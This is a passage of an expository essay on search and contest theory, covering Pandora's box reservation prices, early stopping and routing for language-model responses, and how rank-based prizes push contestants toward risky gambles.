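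A searcher can also use reservation prices to choose among projects that can be abandoned halfway. Beyhaghi and Cai describe an extension by Kleinberg and colleagues in which opening a box takes several stages, and each stage costs money and reveals more about the prize. After each stage, the searcher recalculates the box's reservation price and continues with whichever box has the highest one.

Some searchers benefit from more than the best prize. Weitzman noted that a cheap, low-risk project can be worth trying first if it earns money while the search continues. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (Olszewski and Weber, 2015) shows that a version of his rules works for all costs and odds only if each lesser prize adds a separate amount that depends on its own size.

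Weitzman also assumed that Pandora must open a box before she can take its prize. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this assumption. Without it, the best order can change. In her example, a student has offers from two schools and can visit them before choosing. Each visit costs 0.25. School A is worth 5 with probability 0.25, 2 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.25. School B is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0.

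In Weitzman's model, the student visits A first because its reservation price is 4 and B's is 2.5. In Doval's model, the student should start with B. If B turns out to be worth 0, the student accepts A without visiting it and saves the cost of the visit. If B is worth 3, the student visits A as well. This plan is worth 2.63 on average, compared with 2.56 for visiting A first.

Doval also found that Weitzman's order remains right in some cases, such as when all boxes cost the same to open and any two differ by a mean-preserving spread. The riskiest box is then the best one to inspect and the worst to take unopened, so the searcher loses nothing by opening it first, and only the last box might be worth taking unopened.

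### When waiting costs too much

Even with alpha and omega, trying one project at a time can lose more value through delay than it saves in spending. Suppose the department can run projects in parallel. It starts omega now and alpha one period later, so that both finish after two periods. In today's money, the two projects cost 20 + 15/1.1 = 33.6. The larger of the two savings averages 110, which is worth 90.9 today. The plan is therefore worth 57.3, more than the 56.3 from the best one-at-a-time plan.

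A simple calculation shows when two attempts should run together. Suppose that each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, that waiting for a round of results costs w, and that the searcher needs only one success. Compared with making two attempts in turn, running them together wastes the second if the first succeeds, which costs p × c on average. It saves a round of waiting if the first fails, which is worth (1 − p) × w. The pair is better if

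w/c > p/(1 − p).

If an attempt succeeds 20 per cent of the time, running two together is better than running them one at a time once a round of waiting costs more than a quarter as much as an attempt. If it succeeds 2 per cent of the time, that threshold falls to about a fiftieth. The case for running attempts in batches is therefore strongest for long shots, because a second attempt is rarely redundant.

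Larger batches become worthwhile as waiting costs more. If each attempt costs 1 and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the cheapest plan is to run two attempts per round when a round of waiting costs 0.1, six when it costs 1 and 17 when it costs 10, continuing until one succeeds. Scherer's mix of parallel and series trials is a plan of this kind. If the deadline leaves time for only one round, the searcher has to use a single fixed batch.

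The same choice arises with language models, which can produce many responses at once. Someone waiting for a reply may prefer a fixed batch of ten, while someone running a large job overnight can save computing costs by stopping early.

### Stopping early with a language model

Repeated responses from one model to the same prompt are like identical boxes, so their order does not matter and the searcher only has to decide when to stop. If the searcher knew the distribution of scores, they could set one reservation price and stop at the first response that scores above it. For example, if scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and each response costs 0.01, the reservation price is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. One response in 100 scores higher than this, so the searcher needs about 100 responses on average.

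In practice, the searcher does not know the distribution of scores for a new prompt, so Kalayci and colleagues designed an algorithm that estimates it during the search. After a minimum number of responses, the algorithm fits a curve to the better half of the scores and estimates the reservation price. The estimate is deliberately high, so the algorithm is less likely to stop too soon after only a few responses. It stops when the best response so far beats the estimate.

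Scores from a reward model (a model trained to rate responses) also vary in scale from prompt to prompt. The researchers therefore converted each score into a rough estimate of the chance that a user would accept the response. They treated any response at or above the estimated 99th percentile for its prompt as certain to be accepted.

They tested the algorithm on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, which made 1,600 combinations. For each combination they generated 960 responses and put them in 100 random orders. They then compared the algorithm with ordinary best-of-n in three ways:

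- When they subtracted the cost of responses from their value, the algorithm matched or beat the best fixed n in nearly all cases, without knowing that n beforehand.
- When both methods used the same average number of responses, the algorithm found the higher-scoring response more than 54 per cent of the time at most costs, with ties counted as half.
- When both methods had to reach the same quality, the algorithm needed 15 to 35 per cent fewer responses, at target acceptance rates of 75 per cent or more.

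A win rate of 54 per cent is only a small improvement on an even chance, so the main benefit is the computing saved by generating fewer responses to a prompt once a good one has turned up. All the language models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers measured quality with the same reward models that chose the responses, so the results do not show what happens when the scores are unreliable.

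### Choosing between different models

The order also matters when the boxes are different models. In *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) study a router, which sends each question to one of several models. The router always has an estimate of how well each model will do that takes little compute, and it can spend more compute to get a better one. For mathematics problems, the better estimate comes from reading the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's reasoning. Opening a box means getting this better estimate rather than making a full attempt.

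The router calculates a reservation price for each model, which is higher when the model's score is more uncertain. Suppose getting a better estimate reduces the router's payoff by 0.02, and the router's estimates follow normal distributions. A model with an expected score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a reservation price of 0.60. A second model with an expected score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a reservation price of 0.68, so the router should check the second model first.

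As in Doval's version, the router can choose a model without first getting the better estimate. This option makes finding the best strategy too hard in general, so the researchers used a simpler one that sets aside at most one model as a fallback to use without that estimate. Models also tend to do well or badly on the same questions, so the router recalculates the reservation prices after each estimate.

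The researchers tested the router on three tasks: choosing between two models for mathematics problems, among three models for factual questions, and among more than 100 open-weight models. Two of the three models for factual questions could look up documents. The table gives the average loss, which is the shortfall from the best model in hindsight plus the cost of the better estimates, so lower is better. The figures are averaged over a range of prices for those estimates.

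| Method | Mathematics | Factual questions | Over 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap estimates only | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Better estimates for every model | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Better estimates for close calls | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
| Reservation prices | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

Reservation prices did best or tied for best on every task. They cut the loss by about 21 per cent on factual questions and 10 per cent in mathematics compared with cheap estimates alone, but by only 2 per cent with the large set of models.

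The close-calls method checks models whose rough estimates are near the top, and it did almost as well on two of the three tasks. However, it didn't have to work out how many better estimates to get, because the researchers gave it the same total that the reservation-price method had used. On those two tasks, most of the improvement seems to come from knowing how often to get a better estimate, and little from choosing which models to check.

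Fisch and colleagues also tried an arrangement without a central router, in which one model bids independently. The platform sets a price for each question based on how well the other models should do, and the bidder decides whether to pay for a better estimate of its own performance before it accepts the question. When the platform based the price on the cheap, noisy estimates, the bidder's strategy raised its own profit but sent some questions to less capable models. A router that makes the whole decision has no such conflict, because it accounts for every cost and benefit.

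## The case that contests for first place make rivals gamble

Unlike funders or searchers, contestants care only about where their attempts rank. A narrow win is worth as much to them as a wide one, and a close second can be worth as little as last place.

Economists first studied pay by rank as a sensible way to make people work. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, consider a firm that pays W1 to whichever of two workers produces more and W2 to the other. A worker's output is his effort plus luck. (By effort they mean mainly the skills that people build up early in a career.) If the two are equally able, each should work until

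C'(e) = (W1 − W2) × g(0).

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, W1 − W2 is the gap between the prizes, and g(0) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of winning. Extra effort changes the result only when the two workers would otherwise nearly tie, so g(0) is small when luck varies a lot. If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, g(0) is about 0.28/σ, so doubling σ halves the effect of extra effort on the chance of winning.

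A firm that knows σ can make up for this by widening the gap. Lazear and Rosen show that, with the right gap, risk-neutral workers work exactly as hard as they would if the firm paid them the full value of what they produce. They assume that workers cannot choose σ, but note in a footnote that this assumption doesn't affect the result for risk-neutral workers.

### Taking risks to save effort

Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let contestants choose the spread of their output as well as its average. Hvide found instead that, if a wider spread carries no penalty, the only equilibrium has too much risk and little effort. Real contestants often have this choice. *Grind or Gamble?* gives the examples of chief executives, who can enter a stable or unstable market, and fund managers, who can hold a safe or risky portfolio.

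Suppose the winner gets 10 more than the loser, and effort e reduces a contestant's payoff by e²/2. The last column shows each contestant's average payoff minus the loser's prize.

| Standard deviation of each contestant's luck | Effort | Cost of effort | Chance of winning | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.82 | 3.98 | 50% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 50% | 4.01 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 50% | 4.75 |

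The two contestants are equally good and work equally hard, so each wins half the time however much luck is involved. Taking more risk therefore doesn't help either of them win, but it makes the result depend more on luck and less on effort, so both can work less hard.

A contestant who takes more risk can lead both sides to put in less effort, even if his rival takes no extra risk. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) describes Hvide's game, in which two contestants choose their risk first and then their effort. If one raises his standard deviation from 1 to 2 and the other stays at 1, both cut their effort to 1.78, and each gains 3.41 on average instead of 1.02. The paper also finds that overconfident contestants can choose less risk than rational ones, perhaps because a contestant who thinks he is ahead does not want luck to decide the result.

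The firm could widen the gap again, but this soon becomes impractical. If a unit of output is worth 1 and effort costs the same as before, the efficient level of effort is 1. With a standard deviation of 1, the firm should pay the winner 2.77 and charge the loser 0.77. If contestants can raise the standard deviation to 4, the firm has to pay the winner 8.09 and charge the loser 6.09. If they can raise it without limit, no gap is wide enough to produce the efficient level of effort.

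### Taking risks to win

A contest between two equals is a special case because exactly half the contestants win. When fewer than half win, risk also raises the chance of winning. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) shows that a contestant should prefer a riskier distribution of performance in that case, and a less risky one when more than half win.

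Suppose a very large field of contestants has normally distributed scores and the top tenth win. A typical contestant has to score 1.28 standard deviations above average to win, which he does 10 per cent of the time. If he doubles his own standard deviation and keeps the same average, the winning score is 0.64 of his standard deviations above average, and his chance of winning rises to 26 per cent. The same change lowers his chance from 90 to 74 per cent if the top 90 per cent win, and leaves it at 50 per cent if the top half win.

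Doubling the spread gives a contestant such a large advantage only if nobody else does it. If everyone doubles, the winning score moves twice as far from the average and each contestant's chance of winning returns to 10 per cent. Gaba and colleagues still find that taking more risk is a contestant's best response whatever the others do.

They find that the same one-half rule applies to correlation. When few win, a contestant gains if his score is less correlated with his rivals' scores. If half the variance in everyone's scores comes from a shared source, such as a common method, a contestant in the same large field who switches to an unrelated method with the same average and spread raises his chance of finishing in the top tenth from 10 to 23 per cent.

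### Gambling for one hundredth more

In these examples, taking more risk doesn't change the average score. Contestants may also accept a much lower average for a tiny improvement in their best possible result. Suppose ten rivals compete for one prize, and each can either score 1 for certain or take a gamble that scores 1.01 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The gamble's average score is only about 0.2.

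As with the gamble in the first section, a lone gambler among nine safe players doubles his chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.2. If all ten gamble, each again wins with probability 0.1, but there is an 11 per cent chance that every entry scores 0. The expected best score falls from 1 when everyone plays safe to 0.90 when everyone gambles.

In one equilibrium, nine players gamble and the tenth plays safe. The safe player wins whenever all nine gamblers fail, which happens with probability 0.13. If he gambled too, his chance would fall to 0.1, so all ten gambling is not an equilibrium. Each of the nine gamblers wins with probability 0.096.

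As with the earlier gamble, a funder who owned all ten attempts would choose the same combination, which gives an expected best score of 1.009. The contest's organiser can expect the same best score in this equilibrium.

The rivals may struggle to agree on who plays safe, because the safe player has the best chance of winning. If they can't coordinate, each has to choose at random, and in the equilibrium where they all follow the same rule, each gambles with probability 0.90. The best score is then 1.01 about 86 per cent of the time and 1 about 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining 4 per cent, all ten gamble and fail. The expected best score is 0.97, which is worse for the organiser than the score of 1 it would get if nobody could gamble. The average entry scores 0.28, and each rival still wins only one time in ten.

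Costs widen the gap between what is best for the funder and what contestants do. For a funder who already has a safe attempt, a first gamble adds only 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 to the expected best score. If an attempt costs more than that, the funder should make one safe attempt and stop. But ten contestants will enter if a tenth of the prize covers the cost of an attempt, and most of them will gamble.

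### When to stop gambling

Many contestants can watch how a gamble is going and decide whether to continue. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) gives the example of casino tournaments. Players pay to enter, receive chips and gamble with them. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins the entry money, minus a fee for the casino.

In the model, n players each start with wealth x0, which then moves up and down at random. A player can stop at any time and keep what he has, but if his wealth reaches zero he is out. Nobody sees how the others are doing. The player who stops with the most wins the prize, and the wealth itself is worth nothing to him.

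No player should stop at once, even if the gamble loses money on average. Feng and Hobson (2016), in *Gambling in Contests with Random Initial Law*, explain the reason using a fair gamble. If a rival stops at 1, a player starting from 1 can continue until he has either 1.01 or nothing, and he wins with probability 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent. Aiming for 1.001 would improve his chances further. A rival can exploit any predictable stopping point in this way, so players have to stop at random levels.

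When the gamble is fair, a player in equilibrium must be indifferent between stopping and going on at any level where players sometimes stop. Someone with wealth x who continues until he has 2x or nothing succeeds half the time, so stopping at 2x must win twice as often as stopping at x. More generally, the chance of winning must be proportional to the wealth at which a player stops. Each of the n players has a 1/n chance at the start, so stopping at the starting wealth x0 must also win with probability 1/n, and stopping at x wins with probability x/(n·x0).

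A player who stops at x wins if all n − 1 rivals finish lower. If F(x) is the probability that one rival finishes at or below x, then F(x)^(n−1) = x/(n·x0), and so

F(x) = (x/(n·x0))^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and n·x0.

With two players, every finish between 0 and 2·x0 is equally likely. Each player can achieve this by secretly drawing a number between 0 and 1 and stopping as soon as his wealth has risen or fallen by that fraction of x0. More players make the results far more lopsided. With x0 = 1:

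| Players | Highest possible finish | Median finish | Chance of finishing above the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 42% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.31 | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 23% |

The gamble is fair, so the average finish is 1 in every row. But with ten players, half lose at least 98 per cent of what they started with. This loss doesn't matter to them, because second place is worth no more than last.

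A player who starts behind takes even more risk. Suppose one of two players starts with 1 and the other with 0.5. Seel and Strack show that the second should gamble until he has either 1 or nothing and, if he reaches 1, then play as his rival does. He goes broke half the time before drawing level, and he wins one contest in four.

### When the gamble loses money

In their main result, Seel and Strack prove that when two players compete using gambles that lose money on average, the average loss first rises as the odds worsen and then falls. Worse odds increase a player's loss for each hour he gambles, but they also make him stop sooner.

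The table shows the average final amount for players who start with 100, calculated from the equilibrium formula. The measure of the odds is the chance that a player who gambles until he has either doubled his money or lost it all will double it.

| Chance of doubling before going broke | Average finish, two players | Average finish, ten players |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (fair) | 100 | 100 |
| 45% | 97 | 76 |
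| 25% | 92 | 52 |
| 10% | 91 | 47 |
| 4% | 92 | 46 |
| 1% | 94 | 47 |
| One in a million | 98 | 63 |

The number of rivals matters more than the odds. Two players lose at most about 9 per cent on average, while ten lose 24 per cent on a gamble that is only slightly unfair. Seel and Strack wrote in 2012 that losses are highest when the process "decreases only slightly in expectation". In the abstract of the 2013 journal version, they instead put the highest losses at an intermediate negative value. The later wording fits ten players better, because they lose most when the chance of doubling is about 4 per cent.

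These losses depend on players being able to stop when they are ahead. Seel and Strack point out that if two players had to fix a stopping time in advance, both would stop immediately whenever the gamble lost money on average. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) ran an experiment to test what they describe as the theory's two robust predictions, that risk-taking is widespread and that losses do not simply grow as the odds worsen.

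### Paying for the score instead of the rank

Seel and Strack's remedy is to pay each contestant in proportion to his result. A fund manager who receives a fixed share of the fund's final value has no reason to take a gamble that loses money on average. In the 1.01 example, every contestant would choose the certain 1.

The organiser must then be able to measure how good each entry is. Lazear and Rosen thought contests were most useful where this is difficult, because it can be much cheaper to see who did better than to measure what each person produced. They contrast salesmen, whose sales are easy to count and who are typically paid by results, with executives, whose output is hard to observe and who compete for promotion.

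A fixed standard needs less measurement. Lazear and Rosen show that a payment for beating a suitable standard can make people work as hard as a contest does. If the organiser in the 1.01 example pays the same amount for every entry that scores at least 1, all ten contestants play safe, because a safe attempt always earns the payment and a gamble earns it only 20 per cent of the time. But the organiser has to know where to set the standard. If it were set at 1.01, a safe attempt would never earn the payment, and everyone would gamble.

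### Rewarding moderate results

Hvide finds that a contest can have an equilibrium with low risk and high effort if the highest prize goes to the contestant with the "most moderate" output. He suggests that this may help explain why some workplaces have norms that seem to promote mediocrity.

A prize for the entry closest to a moderate score discourages good gambles as well as bad ones. Suppose the organiser sets that score at 1. In the 1.01 example, everyone plays safe, which avoids the waste. But everyone would also play safe if the gamble could score 2 with probability 0.2, as in the first section. The best score would then be 1, whereas ten gambles would have produced an expected best of 1.79.

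An organiser could also punish contestants for bad judgement. Feng and Hobson (2018), in *Gambling in Contests with Regret*, add a penalty to Seel and Strack's contest for losers who could have won by stopping at a different time. The effect depends on which mistakes the organiser punishes:

- A penalty for stopping too soon works exactly like adding more rivals. With ten contestants and a penalty as large as the prize, they gamble as if there were 19 of them.
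- A penalty for stopping too late makes contestants stop sooner.
- A penalty for both mistakes leaves the original equilibrium unchanged.

A firm that dismisses managers for missing a rise in the market would therefore make the gambling worse.

### Paying more than one prize

The one-half rule suggests another remedy, letting more contestants win. If a gamble lowers the average as much as in the 1.01 example, the organiser can deter it by rewarding far fewer than half of them. With three equal prizes, each contestant has a 30 per cent chance of winning one if everyone plays safe. Switching to the gamble would cut his chance to 20 per cent, so nobody has a reason to switch first.

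More equal prizes also affect how hard people work. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) cites an earlier result for contests in which people choose their effort but not their risk. In these contests, more equal prizes raise effort if each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, and lower it if each is easier. When contestants can also choose their risk, the paper finds that a single prize produces the most effort in a wide range of cases. This finding supports winner-take-all and is hard to reconcile with Hvide's pessimism.

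*Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) studies how an organiser should divide a fixed sum among the ranks in Seel and Strack's contest. It proves that more equal rewards always make contestants stop sooner on average. If the gamble loses money on average, more equal rewards also raise the contestants' average final amount. Paying everyone the same except whoever comes last raises it the most.

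The next table applies their formulas to ten contestants who each start with 1 and face a fair gamble. The organiser splits the money equally among the top ranks and pays the others nothing.

| Equal prizes | Highest possible finish | Median finish | Average of the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.02 | 5.26 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 3.95 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.30 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
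| 7 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Adding a second prize does little for the median contestant and lowers the value of the best entry by a quarter. With five prizes, the median contestant finishes where he started, but the best entry is worth less than half as much as with one prize. Paying more ranks doesn't always help the middle of the field. In the table, the median falls again with nine prizes, and Nutz and Zhang show that to raise the expected finish of whoever comes fifth, the organiser should pay the first seven equally.

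The trade-off remains when the gamble loses money on average. Suppose ten contestants start with 100 and have a 25 per cent chance of doubling before going broke. With a single prize, they finish with 52 on average, and the best entry averages 206. With nine equal prizes, those averages are 98 and 107. Nutz and Zhang prove that in this contest a single prize gives the highest expected best entry whatever the odds, so if an organiser uses only that entry, adding prizes to protect the other contestants lowers its expected value.

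## The case that a winner-take-all prize still serves the organiser

In Seel and Strack's model, contestants start with fixed wealth and choose only how much risk to take with it. In most contests, people must first produce something, so an organiser also needs to know how a single prize affects effort.

Kim and colleagues give the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, which the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held to find the best locomotive. The builders chose both how hard to work and how risky a design to work on. One entry, Cycloped, was relatively predictable because a horse powered it. Another, Novelty, might have been more powerful than any engine before it, but it could also have failed spectacularly. The winner, Rocket, combined several recent innovations.

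In the model, each contestant chooses how much effort to make, then adds a random amount to his output. He can choose any distribution for that amount, at no further effort, as long as it averages zero and never takes his output below zero. The organiser divides a fixed sum among the contestants by rank. Kim and colleagues find that giving the whole sum to the winner produces the highest expected effort, whether extra units of effort get steadily harder, get steadily easier, or switch once from one pattern to the other.

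When extra effort always gets harder, though, the single prize only ties for first place. Suppose ten contestants compete for a total of 10, and effort e costs e²/2. Their formulas give these results:

| | One prize | Nine equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Average output without gambling | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| Average output with gambling | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected best entry without gambling | 3.08 | 1.49 |
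| Expected best entry with gambling | 5.26 | 1.11 |

Even without gambling, contestants have to be unpredictable, because a rival could beat any known level of effort by working slightly harder. With one prize, most of them do very little and a few work extremely hard, which raises the average cost of output when each extra unit is harder to produce. Gambling makes results unpredictable without this uneven effort. Everyone puts in an effort of 1 and leaves the rest to luck, which costs each contestant 0.5 instead of an average of 1. The organiser gets a higher average result and a much better best entry, and the contestants are better off too.

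With nine equal prizes, gambling lowers average output from 1.40 to 1. An organiser who cares about the average and can prevent gambling should therefore share the prize. The case for winner-take-all is much stronger for an organiser who uses only the best entry.

### The effective cost of output

Kim and colleagues derive their result from a contestant's cost of producing a given pattern of output when he can combine effort and luck as he likes.

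A contestant who wants an even chance of producing 0 or 2 can get it in two ways. He can toss a coin to choose an effort of 0 or 2, or he can put in an effort of 1 and take a fair gamble that ends at 0 or 2. If effort e costs e²/2, the coin toss costs 1 on average and the gamble costs 0.5, so he should gamble. If effort instead costs 2√e, so that each extra unit costs less than the last, the coin toss costs 1.41 on average and the gamble costs 2, so he should vary his effort.

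A contestant can find the cheapest combination for any other pattern of output in the same way. Kim and colleagues show that in equilibrium its cost equals the average of a "virtual cost" attached to each level of output. When effort costs e²/2 and everyone puts in an effort of 1, the virtual cost is the straight line that touches the cost curve at 1:

virtual cost of output y = y − 0.5.

Each extra unit of output adds 1 to the virtual cost, however high the output is, because the contestant can reach it by gambling instead of working harder. When effort costs 2√e, nobody gambles and the virtual cost equals the cost of effort. Whatever the original cost curve, the virtual cost never gets steeper as output rises.

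The contest now works like one without luck, in which contestants pay the virtual cost of whatever they produce. A contestant must do equally well from every output that he sometimes produces. An output of 0 never wins and has a virtual cost of −0.5, which leaves him with 0.5. An output of y must leave him with the same amount, so

10 × (chance of winning) − (y − 0.5) = 0.5,

and his chance of winning is y/10. This is also the chance in Seel and Strack's contest when ten players start with 1 and the gamble is fair, which is why the expected best entry is again 5.26.

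More unequal prizes make output more dispersed. If virtual cost rises linearly with output, dispersion does not change the average cost, so average output stays the same. If each extra unit of output adds less cost than the last, dispersion lowers the average cost of producing a given average output. Because the contestants are competing for the same total prize, they produce more until that saving is gone. With an effort cost of 2√e, average output is 1.32 with one prize and 0.26 with nine equal prizes.

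A single prize also gives the highest expected best entry when extra effort always gets harder, always gets easier, or gets harder and then easier. If it gets easier and then harder, Kim and colleagues prove that a single prize gives the highest average output but not, in general, the highest expected best entry. They suspect that it gives the highest average output for every cost curve, but haven't proved it.

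The tie between ways of dividing the prize assumes that contestants can take risks at no cost. If each extra unit of effort is harder than the last and taking risks is costly, winner-take-all produces less effort than any other division. If contestants instead have to pay to reduce risk, as a manufacturer does to prevent errors, winner-take-all has the advantage.

The advice also changes when contestants can't choose how much luck affects their results. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, find that a single prize maximises total effort if extreme luck is very rare, but that sharing the prize is better if extreme luck is common enough. The advice can change again when nobody knows whether the innovation is possible. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017), in *Contests for Experimentation*, find that a single prize is best if the organiser announces every success immediately,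 but that hiding successes and sharing the prize equally can sometimes produce more innovation. When successes are public, contestants who hear of none know that everyone has failed so far, and may give up.

### Why contestants still work

Hvide's contestants could also make their results more random without penalty, and they ended up taking a lot of risk and making little effort. Bad luck could lower a result without limit, and luck did not depend on effort. When luck varied enormously, a contestant who made no effort could still win almost half the time against one rival.

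In Kim and colleagues' contest, a contestant can gamble on his output, but it must average out to his effort and can never be negative. If he makes no effort, his output is therefore always zero and he can't gamble. With an effort of 1, he has at most a one-in-five chance of producing 5, and doubling his effort would double that maximum.

In the example, effort e depends on the lowest possible output, L, and solves (e − L) × e = 1.

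| Lowest possible output | Effort | Expected best entry |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.10 | 43.2 |
| −1 | 0.62 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.3 |
| 0.71 | 1.41 | 4.4 |

As the floor drops, effort collapses much as it does in Hvide's contest. Kim and colleagues also explain in a footnote that contestants can choose their luck freely only once their effort is fixed, and that a contestant who wants more risk should work harder. They note that Hvide and others restrict the shapes that luck can take, while their own model allows any shape. That difference alone can't explain why contestants still exert effort, since every row of the table allows any shape above the floor.

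The last row shows the most effort the organiser could hope for, because each contestant wins 1 on average and an effort of 1.41 costs him exactly 1. In a 2022 draft, Kim and colleagues reported that a suitable "stop-loss" rule, which limits how much risk contestants can take, achieves this maximum. In the example, a floor of 0.71 would achieve it but would reduce the expected best entry from 5.3 to 4.4, so an organiser who uses only the winning entry should not want the rule.

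Whether there is a limit to how bad an entry's result can be depends on what people are competing to do. A locomotive that breaks down at a trial is worth about nothing to the railway, but a trader who borrows to bet can lose far more than he started with. Hvide's result is therefore probably a better guide to trading contests than to design competitions.

### More output, but too much haste

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model that doesn't separate effort from luck. Contestants choose a whole distribution of results, and better distributions take more work. He finds that more unequal prizes make output higher on average and riskier. The finding comes from the same kind of curve as before, since he assumes that each further gain in performance takes no more work than the last. It therefore extends Kim and colleagues' result to another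 kind of contest, but it doesn't show that the result would hold if further gains got harder.

Higher output can cost more than it is worth. Whitmeyer also studies a patent race, in which the first firm to make a discovery wins the whole prize. He compares the race with what a planner would choose if she gave every firm the same research plan and counted all their costs. The competing firms put in more effort than the planner would want, and their breakthroughs tend to come sooner.

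Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million, the interest rate is 5 per cent a year, and a rival will make the discovery in March. A firm that makes it in February wins nearly all of the $100 million, but society gains only one extra month's use, worth about $0.4 million. The firm would be willing to spend far more than that to win.

In Whitmeyer's model, the prize equals the full value of the discovery. If society gains much more than the winner collects, as it may from a vaccine, the extra speed could be worth paying for. But rivals can still waste money. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* shows that when firms can discover different things, together they may produce too much knowledge even though each does less research than would be best for society.

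### Who should call gambling excessive

In the fair gambling contest, the best of the ten entries averages 5.26, although half of the players lose almost everything. In 92 per cent of contests, the best entry beats the 1 that the organiser would get without gambling.

An organiser who counted only the expected best entry would want the contestants to gamble even more. Suppose a funder owns all ten attempts and takes each one to M or nothing. A fair gamble from 1 reaches M with probability 1/M, so the expected best is

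M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)^10).

This is 6.51 when M is 10 and 9.56 when M is 100. It approaches 10 as M grows but can't exceed it, because the ten results add up to 10 on average and the best can't be worth more than all of them together. Contestants never go beyond 10, because a finish of 10 already guarantees first place. (A funder who chose an M of 1,000 would have an expected best of 9.96 but would end up with nothing 99 per cent of the time, so this advice suits only someone who can afford to fail repeatedly.)

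Whether the gambling is excessive therefore depends on how much the gamble loses on average, how much better a success is, and who bears the losses. The next table compares gambles from the previous section, with every contestant's safe result set to 1. The third column of numbers is for an organiser who uses the best entry but must cover the nine losers' losses.

| What contestants can do | Best entry | Average entry | Best entry minus losers' losses | Who should object |
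|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe only | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Take a fair gamble | 5.26 | 1 | 1 | Nobody who is neutral about risk |
| Take a gamble with a 25% chance of doubling before going broke | 2.06 | 0.52 | −3.8 | Anyone who bears the losses |
| Take one gamble that pays 1.01 with probability 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.28 | −6.2 | Everyone, including an organiser who uses only the best entry |

The second gamble halves the average value of the entries and doubles the value of the best one. An outside organiser who gets the winning design for a fixed prize should welcome it, while an employer who pays for the failed projects should forbid it. If ten fund managers compete, investors who own shares in all ten funds should also object, because they receive the average return.

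The last gamble lowers the average too much for such a small improvement. Contestants take it because only their rank matters to them. If they all gamble with the same probability, as in the last row, the organiser gains from the gambling only if a success is worth more than about 1.04. The contestants would behave the same whether it was worth 1.01, 1.04 or 100.

Some organisers want to find the best person rather than the best entry, as when a firm uses a contest to decide whom to promote. Gambling by contestants then hurts the organiser even if it improves the winning result, because the winner may just be lucky. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (Fang and Noe, 2018) shows that lower standards can help such a firm pick able people, since an easier target gives contestants less reason to gamble. It also finds that gambling limits how much the firm can gain by considering more candidates.

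### How many contestants to admit

An organiser who can't control how contestants gamble can still decide how many of them to let in. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, studied a sponsor who can't observe research effort or prove in court how good a result is. An ordinary contract won't work, so the sponsor offers a fixed prize for the best innovation. Researchers pay for one random draw at a time and submit their best result. Taylor found that each researcher does less research as more compete, so the sponsor should not let everyone in.

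Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Distribution-Free Equilibrium in Search Contests*, study a similar contest with no limit on the number of draws. Every contestant keeps drawing until he finds something above a threshold. An entry at the threshold is certain to lose, since every rival submits something better, so the expected gain from continuing to search, after its cost, must also be zero. Each contestant therefore expects to spend as much as he expects to win, and together they spend the whole prize on average.

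If the prize is 100 and a draw costs 1, they make 100 draws between them on average, however many contestants there are.

| Contestants | Each holds out for a result in the | Average draws each | Chance that one more draw would beat the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | top 2% | 50 | 0.67% |
| 5 | top 5% | 20 | 0.83% |
| 10 | top 10% | 10 | 0.91% |
| 50 | top 50% | 2 | 0.98% |

Two contestants produce the best winning entry because each can stop after a lucky draw and continue after an unlucky one, like Weitzman's searcher. With 50 contestants, the search is almost the same as making 100 draws at once, where the figure would be 0.99 per cent. A single contestant would win with his first draw, so he would have no reason to search further. The benefit of a small field is fairly modest here, although the sponsor also has fewer entries to judge.

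The case for a small field is stronger when some contestants are more efficient than others. In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1999) have contestants bid for the right to enter. Their result, as summarised by Ganuza and Hauk (2002) in *Allocating Ideas*, is that the sponsor should admit only the two contestants with the lowest costs.

Suppose the sponsor wants ten draws in total, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the draws. Two firms can make draws for 1 each, and a third can make them for 1.5 each. The sponsor needs a prize of 20 with only the two cheaper firms, but 17.5 with all three. If entry fees recover all the firms' expected profits, however, the sponsor pays only for the draws. These cost 10 with two firms and 10.7 with three, because the third firm makes some of them at the higher cost.

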